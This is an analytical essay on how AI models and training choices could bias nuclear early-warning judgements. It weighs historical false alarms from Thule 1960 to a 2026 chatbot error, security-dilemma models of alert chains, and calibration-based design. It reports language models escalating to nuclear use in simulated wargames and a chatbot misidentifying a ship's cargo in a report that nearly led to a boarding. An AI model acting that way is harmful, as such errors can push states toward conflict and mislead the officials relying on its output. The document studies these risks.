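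Elbaum and Panter tested whether users could reduce escalation without retraining the model. They repeated the wargame from 2024 with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. First they lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The average escalation score fell by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Next they restored the original temperature and instructed the model to write about ways to de-escalate before choosing its actions. This reduced the score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. A more general instruction to balance goals against risks reduced the score by 28%.

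The scoring helps explain why reducing randomness had such a large effect. Peaceful actions score as low as −2, while a nuclear attack scores 60. A few random choices can therefore raise the average a lot, even if the model has no consistent preference for force.

The instruction to de-escalate works more like raising the threshold for using force. It makes force less likely whether or not force is justified, so it could also make a model too slow to recommend a necessary defence. The experiment could not detect this because it didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a short instruction can change a small model's behaviour, but Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, and larger ones may respond differently.

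### Isolating the effect of training

None of these studies varies the penalty for missing a threat while keeping the rest of the training the same. The models also differ in their data, size, instructions and safety training, any of which could explain why one escalates more than another. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those newer models.

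A developer could test for this bias directly by training two copies of one model on the same intelligence reports and outcomes, but penalizing missed threats more heavily in one. Both copies would then use the same evidence about new cases to estimate the probability that the rival intended to attack. Any consistent difference between their estimates would come from the heavier penalty, and comparing the estimates with what happened would show whether either copy overstated the threat. The cases would have to be obscure or well disguised, because a model that recognized the Cuban missile crisis, for example, could base its estimate on the fact that the crisis ended without a nuclear war.

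## What past false alarms were caused by and what stopped them

Researchers have not yet isolated how a heavier penalty for missed threats affects a language model. But warning systems have been raising false alarms since 1960, and the causes of several are well documented. Most of the dangerous ones began with a fault, test data or an unusual signal that looked like strong evidence of an attack. This suggests that a low threshold did not cause them, because a low threshold produces false alarms by letting the system count weak evidence as an attack.

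### The Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the computer of a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland misidentified echoes from the Moon as Soviet missiles. A radar system calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. If the computer matches the old echo to a recent pulse, the object seems far closer than it is. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular history, gives the distance the computer calculated as 3,500 kilometres.

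Popular accounts dramatize the incident. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), the radar's signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on their runways, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says NORAD went to its maximum alert level. That last claim may come from confusing two scales. According to Today I Found Out, the top level was on the radar's alarm scale, which rated how likely a missile was, not on the scale of the forces' readiness.

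The official record is less dramatic. The computer predicted no points of impact, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a study of declassified documents, also says officers quickly understood that the report was false, but not how long this took. Today I Found Out adds that radars in Alaska and England could not confirm the contact, but those radars did not begin operating until 1961 and 1963.

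If the 99.9% figure is right, nobody could have known whether it was calibrated, because the radar had barely begun operating.

### Test data in the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens in Colorado showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The same picture appeared at SAC and at the Pentagon's command centre. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter the official explanation that an attack scenario meant for testing had got into the live warning display.

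Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. Another National Security Archive publication gives the figures as 1,400 missiles and eight minutes. By the time the alarm was over, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

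NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation moved into the live display for reasons that investigators could not establish. In a March 1980 letter released by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander wrote that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. UPI (2019) reports that a lieutenant colonel loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine, but the National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion.

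Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was turned down for lack of funds. NORAD built a separate test site afterward, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

Accounts also disagree about whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in a top secret memo less than two weeks after the event, so his account is probably more accurate.

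### The chip that turned zeros into twos

The best-documented false alarms came in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated them for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the communications equipment randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

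At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that in less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

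Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The response continued after officers stopped believing there was an attack. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat and end the incident. But under the procedures, the conference also prompted the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

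The same fault had already put 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen for six seconds on 28 May. It recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the system in its 3 June configuration to find the cause. Bomber crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. Investigators concluded that the chip was at fault, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again.

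The June alarms may also explain a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. According to Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, military assistant William Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had seen no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 study places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200, though not 250.

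Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. Brown called the situation "very serious" in his memo to Carter. The two judgements are compatible because Brown was worried about the computers but trusted the people checking them.

A preference for false alarms shaped the response to the fault but did not cause the fault itself. The Department of Defense explained that SAC starts its bombers' engines even when it knows the data are ambiguous, so that the planes can escape if an attack is real. A low threshold for starting engines is reasonable because crews can easily shut them off again. SAC still tightened the rule after June. Its duty officer had been told to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, the officer in most conditions had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors themselves before alerting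 the crews.

### Sunlight, a research rocket and a drill

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported one American missile and then four more. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the system as newly inaugurated. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like rocket plumes. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false before he could be certain. He later said that a real first strike would not begin with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed.

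No public Soviet review compares with Hart and Goldwater's, so the story relies largely on what Petrov and other officers said years later. Petrov's job was to report what the satellites detected, not to decide on a launch, though popular versions sometimes have him refusing to launch a counterattack. If he had passed the warning on as real, the people who would have made that decision might still have rejected it.

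In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the crews. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* uses the case as an example of accurate but ambiguous data, because the radar tracked the rocket correctly but the Russians took it for a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended within minutes, when the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how seriously Russian commanders took the alarm.

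On 13 January 2018, during an unannounced drill, a state emergency worker sent a message to phones across Hawaii warning of an incoming ballistic missile. No sensor was involved. Federal investigators found that the drill recording had included the words "this is not a drill", and the worker said he had believed it. The military confirmed within minutes that it had detected no launch, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had not prepared one. The alert frightened the public but did not bring nuclear forces closer to war.

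### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The newest case is the only one involving modern AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) reported that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had said the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

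Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report and circulated the report. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was carrying.

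The evidence for the near miss is thin but not trivial. Four anonymous sources told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the region, did not immediately comment.

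The accounts also differ on who found the error. Ynet credits officials who looked at the report more closely shortly before the operation, while The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst. None of the coverage includes how long the preparations lasted.

This false alarm began with an AI system, but it is not evidence that the system had a threat bias. Chatbots make factual mistakes in every direction, and one mistake cannot show which direction is more common. The case is more informative about what happens to an AI's output afterwards. Officers are used to relying on reports in the official format, and nothing in that format showed that a chatbot had identified the cargo. If the chatbot had expressed any doubt, the second step could have removed it.

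### What the causes have in common

| Case | Cause | Furthest response | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar echoes from the Moon | Disputed | Unclear | No predicted impacts |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data | Fighters and president's command aircraft took off | Under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars saw nothing |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Bombers started engines; a command aircraft took off | 33 minutes | Sensors saw nothing; screens disagreed |
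| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Petrov reported a false alarm | Minutes | Only five missiles; radars saw nothing |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Real rocket, misidentified | Yeltsin's briefcase, by his account | Minutes | The rocket's path |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Human error in a drill | Public told to take shelter | 38 minutes | Military saw no launch; state sent correction |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot misidentified cargo | Troops prepared to board | Not reported | Officials checked the report |

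Raising the detection threshold would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979, 1980 or 2018. The 1979 alarm came from a simulated attack designed to look real, so it would have passed any threshold a real attack would pass. In 1980, a faulty chip changed the numbers after NORAD's computers had finished analysing the sensor data, and in Hawaii in 2018 there were no sensor data to analyse. A higher threshold might have helped in 1960, 1983 or 1995, when sensors detected something real and the system or its operators misread it. But there is no public record of how close those signals were to the threshold, or of anyone lowering it to avoid missing an attack.

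Low thresholds do cause false alarms, but most of these are largely forgotten. Hart and Goldwater attribute many of them to satellites that must be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, nearly seven a day. Some followed changes to the sensors, and the rest dealt with things the sensors had actually detected. Officers held another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America.

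Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference. Two were the test data and the faulty chip. In the other two, the sensors had detected real objects:

- On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook part of an old rocket, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile launched from a submarine. Odom took the call at four in the morning. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.
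- On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

These records give little support to the idea that preferring false alarms over missed attacks produces the most dangerous false alarms. Sensitive sensors produced thousands of weak signals, which officers expected and dismissed at the first step. The few alarms caused by faults, however, each looked like a full attack.

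The weak signals of 1979 looked weak, so officers could dismiss them. A model trained with a heavy penalty for missed attacks could make such signals look strong. If it turned a 9% chance of attack into a score of 91%, as in the running example, ordinary glare could look as convincing to officers as the test data did. No past incident shows this happening, because the older systems did not learn from weighted examples.

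### Independent sensors, context and time

Officers stopped the American alarms mainly by using a second source of evidence. In both 1979 and 1980, they could check NORAD's processed picture against data directly from satellites and radars. In a real attack, the sensors should also report in a known order, which makes some false alarms easy to spot. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, describes a June 1978 alarm from a radar near the end of the warning sequence. Earlier sensors should have detected a real attack first, so he thought an attack very unlikely from the start. NORAD found the computer error within seven minutes.

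In the running example, an alarm from the first detector means a 9% chance of attack. If a second, independent detector that also catches 99% of attacks reports nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%, well below the commander's 1% threshold.

A second detector's silence is less reassuring in a crisis. If one window in 100 contains an attack, the first alarm raises the chance of an attack to 91%, and the second detector's silence lowers it only to 9%. The commander should then respond, even though the sensor evidence is the same as it would be outside a crisis. Political context therefore matters as much as the sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive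 summarizes, argues that the outcome could have been worse if relations had been bad or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

Political context cannot fully explain why past false alarms did not lead to war, because some occurred when relations were very tense. Petrov rejected his warning less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and other false warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

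Officers also needed time to compare the evidence. This took a few minutes in 1979 and 1980, which is acceptable if missiles take thirty minutes to arrive but not if they take eight. In the Chinese ship case, no missile was in flight, yet officials checked the report only at the last moment. They also had no separate sensor to consult. The chatbot had already merged the public information and the intercepts into one conclusion, so someone had to go back and examine that conclusion.

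Several of the alarms came from new systems. The Thule radar had just started operating in October 1960, NORAD's computer system came into use in 1979, and the Soviet satellites were still new in 1983. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation also mentions a gas pipeline fire that operators mistook for an enemy laser when infrared satellite sensors were new. Operators had not yet learned how these systems fail, and operators of a newly trained AI model would be in the same position.

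The scepticism that helped officers recognise false alarms could also lead them to dismiss a real warning. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts, which were confused for a while on 3 June, could have handled a real attack that began just after the stray data appeared.

### The cases that nobody can study

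All the nuclear false alarms we can study ended without nuclear war. If one had led to war, there might be no investigators or records left. The known cases may therefore make the safeguards look more reliable than they are. If each of the five nuclear alarms in the table had carried a one-in-ten chance of war, the chance of getting through all five would still have been 59%, so surviving them does not prove that the danger was small.

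The details of how each false alarm ended are better evidence than a count of alarms survived. In 1980 several independent checks all indicated that the alarm was false, and no senior leader was close to ordering a launch. In 1983 much more seems to have depended on one officer's judgement.

False alarms have also led to the firing of individual weapons. The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

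Many nuclear alarms are also missing from the record. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had logged such errors before June 1980. The public did not learn of the six-second alarm of 28 May until the government declassified Brown's memo. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation assumes that the Soviet Union had as many mishaps as the United States, which is plausible, but too few Soviet records are open to check.

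The record is even less informative about misses, since no nuclear attack has tested these systems. The case of the Chinese ship also became public only because the error was a false alarm. If the chatbot had mistaken weapons components for ordinary machine parts, no troops would have prepared to board the ship, and CNN probably would not have reported the error.

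## How one side's false alarm becomes the other side's warning

When designers fix in advance how heavily to weigh missed attacks against false alarms, they treat a false alarm as a local nuisance that wastes fuel and keeps crews awake. But other countries watch those crews. When a faulty chip led American bomber crews to start their engines in June 1980, an outside observer could have seen the bombers getting ready without knowing that a chip had failed. A rival that detects such preparations may suspect an attack and put its own forces on alert. The first country may then take that alert as confirmation that its original alarm was right.

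### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but whatever Britain intended, that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

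The dilemma is worst for states that a surprise attack could destroy. Jervis argues that such a state has reason to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger, while a state that could survive an attack can wait for better evidence. For the same reason, a military that considers a missed attack much worse than a false alarm sets a low threshold for warnings. But he holds that the main harms of reacting quickly are lost cooperation and a greater danger of needless arms races and wars. Leaders who don't understand the dilemma count only the money they spend, so they think they can "play it safe" by arming more. A developer makes the same mistake by counting only fuel and lost sleep as the harm from a false alarm.

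Leaders can also misread the rival's reaction. If they assume the rival knows their alert is defensive, they will take its counter-alert as proof of hostile intent. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no one pursues them.

Jervis's historical cases include errors in both directions. In 1914 the European powers believed whoever moved first would gain a decisive advantage, so they were under strong pressure to attack once war seemed likely. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their efforts to avoid a needless conflict helped an aggressor.

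### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether even rational opponents can keep increasing each other's fear of attack. The paper, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

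Schelling's first model produces no spiral of fear. Each side gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Fear of the other side's fear doesn't change either decision, because the chance of an irrational or mistaken attack already determines whether attacking is the better choice.

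Fear can spiral between two sides only if it changes the probability of an attack gradually. Nervousness has this effect on a householder facing a burglar, whose finger tightens on the trigger as the burglar looks more frightened. Schelling found that warning systems can have the same effect on states that act rationally, because a system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or an attacking plane for a seagull. When an attack seems more likely, it is sensible for a commander to retaliate on weaker evidence. A mistaken attack then becomes more likely, which puts the rival in greater danger and gives it reason to do the same.

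These adjustments can level off or keep growing. Suppose each side adds half a percentage point to its chance of a false alarm for every point the other side adds. The product of these responses is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Schelling's equations divide the initial effect of an outside shock by 1 minus this product, so the final effect is a third larger. If each side responds with 0.9 of a point, the final effect is more than five times the initial one. If the product reaches 1, the adjustments never level off.

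Requiring little evidence of an attack can be each side's best response to the other doing the same, even though both would be safer if both required more. In a symmetrical version of the model, both sides would rather have no warning systems than identical ones. But a rival with better warning is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake does the attacker more harm. That can be a reason to require more evidence rather than less.

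Schelling derived all this from assumptions about rational players and did not measure real warning systems. His model also lets a false alarm lead directly to an attack, but the documented American false alarms led at most to alerts.

### Pricing a chain of alerts

An illustrative model can include those alerts. Suppose a false alarm leads a state to put its forces on alert. Each alert has a probability r of provoking an alert on the other side, which may provoke another in return. On average, one false alarm then produces this many alerts:

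1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

Each alert also carries a chance h of war, perhaps through an accident or a clash between nervous forces. If each alert has a local cost C_F and a war costs C_war, the full cost of the false alarm is

(C_F + h × C_war) / (1 − r)

Let the local cost be 1, as before, and let a miss and a war each cost 99. If h is 1% and r is 0.5, a false alarm costs (1 + 0.99) / 0.5 = 3.98. The threshold then rises from 1% to 3.98 / (3.98 + 99), or about 3.9%. With a base rate of one window in 10,000, the evidence must be about 400 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet window, compared with 101 times before.

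| Chance that an alert provokes another (r) | Average number of alerts | Cost of a false alarm | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.98 | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9.95 | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19.9 | 16.7% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39.8 | 28.7% |

At r = 0.8, the threshold is about 9%, which is the chance of attack implied by the alarm in the running example. At r = 0.9, that alarm clearly no longer justifies an alert. As r approaches 1, the cost grows without limit and the threshold approaches 100%. The formula exaggerates here because it lets the chain continue after war begins. If war ends the chain, the cost at r = 1 is 199 and the threshold is 67%.

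The formula also includes both sides' local losses, such as wasted fuel and lost sleep. At r = 0.5, a state that ignored its rival's local losses would choose a threshold of 3.2% instead of 3.9%.

Nobody has measured r or h, and the results depend heavily on them. If the chance of war from each alert were one in 10,000, the threshold at r = 0.5 would be only 2%. Both r and h probably rise in a crisis, when each side watches the other more closely and already partly expects an attack.

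A fixed cost ratio does worst in a crisis. If one window in 100 contains an attack, a system using the 99-to-1 ratio issues an alert on any evidence that favours an attack. If r has meanwhile risen to 0.9, the system should issue an alert only when the evidence is at least about 20 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet window. A developer who put the 99-to-1 weight into the training loss chose it before anyone could know how the rival would react.

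### When both sides run similar systems

The probability r depends partly on the rival's threshold. Suppose states A and B both use the running example's detector and go on alert whenever the chance of attack exceeds 1%. A's detector raises a false alarm, and A puts its bombers on alert. Suppose B knows that A would ready its bombers before 99% of real attacks, and that false alarms make A do so in 0.1% of quiet windows. A's alert is then as informative to B as an alarm from B's own detector. B calculates a 9% chance of attack and goes on alert too, so r is 1 with these thresholds.

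A now sees B's bombers getting ready. If A treats this as independent evidence, its estimate of the chance of attack rises from 9% to 99%. But B was only reacting to A's response to the false alarm, and would have done so whether or not B had been planning an attack, so the correct estimate is still 9%.

The error in this example comes from leaving A's own behaviour out of the calculation, not from a threat bias in either detector. Software could easily make this mistake if its inputs covered only the enemy's forces. A model trained on peacetime data may not learn to allow for the enemy's reactions to A's behaviour, because the two sides seldom provoke each other in peacetime. Messmer regards the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. A threat bias would make matters worse, since leaders who saw 91% instead of 9% might do more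 than order an alert.

One state can shorten the chain by responding to fewer of the other's alerts. If A and B each respond to the other's alert with one of their own with probability 0.9, a false alarm produces ten alerts on average. If B lowers its probability to 0.1, a false alarm in A leads to an average of 1.2 alerts and one in B to 2.1. B therefore gains from its own restraint even if A changes nothing, provided that B can safely wait when A's alert is real.

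An agreement for both sides to demand more evidence would be hard to enforce. Schelling pointed out that inspectors may be able to see a warning system's equipment but not how long its operators will wait to be sure. Inspectors would find it just as hard to see how heavily an AI's loss function weights missed attacks.

### Before launch and after launch

In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) studies misjudgments about whether a rival's aircraft or missiles carry nuclear weapons, a narrower mistake than a false attack alarm. This mistake is easy to make because many aircraft and missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Acton compares the effects of the mistake before and after launch.

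| | Conventional weapon mistaken for nuclear | Nuclear weapon mistaken for conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The state overestimates the rival's readiness to use nuclear weapons and underestimates its conventional strength | The state overlooks a nuclear threat or underestimates the danger of attacking the weapon |
| After launch | The state wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack has begun | Little extra danger, because a nuclear attack is already under way |

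Most of the debate has been about mistakes made after a launch, but Acton thinks mistakes made before one are probably more dangerous. Uncertainty before a launch can last for weeks, which gives leaders time to take many steps short of a nuclear strike. They are more likely to take one of these steps than to launch. A state can also cause escalation at this stage by overlooking a nuclear weapon, for instance if it bombs missiles it wrongly believes are conventional. More countries could also be involved, because any nuclear-armed state can detect some of a rival's preparations and react to them. Only the United States and Russia have the equipment and procedures to launch a nuclear response before incoming warheads explode, though China may be moving in that direction.

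The feedback model therefore applies mainly before launch. Once a system reports missiles in flight, leaders have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own, so there is little time for a chain of alerts.

Acton's best historical example of such a chain comes from the 1973 Yom Kippur War. The United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was transporting nuclear warheads to Egypt, which helped cause an American nuclear alert. That alert may have prompted the Soviet Union to begin its own. The episode is evidence that r can be above zero in a crisis, but Acton does not treat the link between the two alerts as certain.

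Both errors occurred around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American leaders assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft carried nuclear weapons. American intelligence also classified about 80 Soviet cruise missiles in Cuba as conventional, although the Soviet Union had sent nuclear warheads for them. American planners preparing to invade the island therefore seriously underestimated its defences. An invasion based on that mistake could have started a nuclear war.

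The weighting of misses against false alarms that suits launch detection may be wrong for judging attack preparations, because the relative harm of the two errors may differ. A false alarm about preparations can provoke the rival into making real ones, while a miss can encourage a reckless attack. Both errors do more harm than a count of wasted alerts would suggest.

### Recent warnings about AI

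Much recent writing on AI and nuclear war is about how people will react to a machine's output. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has led researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

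Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official has to interpret the movement. A calibrated system would not remove the danger of the official misreading it, because the system could correctly report that the rival has gone on alert without being able to show that the rival did so out of fear.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Support was 31.6% when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill two million. When participants later compared the two strikes, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but the share who supported using one or the other rose to 40%. Slovic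 and Lin explain the weak response to the number of deaths as "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the scale of suffering.

In the feedback model, numbing would lead people to set C_war too low and so tolerate too many false alarms. This is an inference, because the survey asked members of the public about a deliberate strike, not officers about an uncertain warning. The survey supports the claim that people weigh mass deaths badly, but it doesn't test what AI adds.

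The American plan to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026, which followed a chatbot's error, is a closer example of this problem. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the incident as a neglected route to war between nuclear powers. China would have seen armed Americans boarding the ship but not the chatbot's mistake. Because the boarding did not happen, nobody knows how China would have responded. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* similarly reports that in one set of simulated crises between language models, some moves escalated by accident, and the opponent saw the action but not that it was unintended.

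Diplomacy has so far focused on a later stage, the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Messmer notes that Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of that decision, and suggests extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states. Such an agreement would not by itself prevent AI from contributing to a chain of alerts before any launch decision.

### The case for sensitive warning

Sensitive warning systems can also prevent war by deterring surprise attacks. If winning by surprise is worth twice as much as peace in Schelling's model, then without warning systems each side does better to attack when it expects the other to hold back. If the victim's system detects more than half of all attacks, attacking has a lower expected value than peace. Schelling concluded that some risk of false alarms may be necessary in such a case. A state that raised its warning threshold too far might avoid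 false alarms but invite a real attack, so the base rate of attacks depends partly on the threshold.

This is a strong argument for having a warning system but a weaker one for making it extremely sensitive. The very high threshold on the running example's ROC curve still catches 87.5% of attacks, so the expected gain from a surprise attack would be 0.25, compared with 1 for peace. Catching 99% would reduce the gain to 0.02, but an attacker who responds to these incentives already has ample reason to hold back at 0.25. An attacker who is reckless, or believes war is coming anyway, might not be deterred at either detection rate.

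Better detection can also calm a frightened state. Jervis argues that inspection can relieve immediate fears and give warning of later dangers, which makes cooperation easier. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation, used well, could give leaders more time in a crisis and reduce accidents. A rich state may even gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system. Schelling compares two hostile states to business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault because neither fully trusts the other. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy one for them.

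The effect of better sensors depends on what they detect. A system that reliably recognizes launches makes it harder for either side to attack by surprise, but one that finds hidden missile launchers may help its owner plan such an attack. The World Economic Forum (2018) warns in *Resilience, Peace and Security* that all-seeing surveillance might convince a rival that it could lose its ability to strike back. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises a similar concern about combining AI, widespread sensors and precise conventional weapons. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most worried about losing their deterrent to be the most willing to accept risky automation. One country's better surveillance could therefore lead another to adopt a more sensitive and less reliable warning system.

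Some analysts think automation itself could deter attacks. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But a response that is harder for people to stop would also be more dangerous after a false alarm.

The historical record is the best evidence against a high r in ordinary times. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and write that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation. They also cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, which argued that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. If every alert had a 90% chance of provoking another, the record should show false alarms setting off long exchanges of alerts. Leaders and officers seem to have discounted many warnings, and some alerts may have ended before the other side noticed them. The record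 is less reassuring about a severe crisis between states with faster, more automated systems, because there are hardly any such cases to examine.

States can reduce r by making their forces harder to destroy, without making their warning systems less sensitive. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, according to Jervis, some American analysts thought both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. Schelling similarly wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that forces able to survive an attack would help counter the dangers of false alarms and pre-emption.

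## Reporting calibrated probabilities and setting the threshold separately

A military cannot control how a rival reacts to its alerts, but it can control where its own software takes account of the harm from a missed attack. Weighted training builds that harm into the model, which inflates the reported probability of attack. The alternative is to train the model to report the probability as accurately as it can, and to bring in the cost ratio only when someone decides what to do. This design has four steps:

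1. Developers train the model with a proper scoring rule, a loss function whose average is smallest when the model reports the true probability.
2. They compare its probabilities with the outcomes of cases they kept out of training, and correct any consistent gap.
3. They tell everyone who uses the probabilities what base rate lies behind them.
4. A named official sets the threshold for each action, using written estimates of the harm from a miss and from a false alarm.

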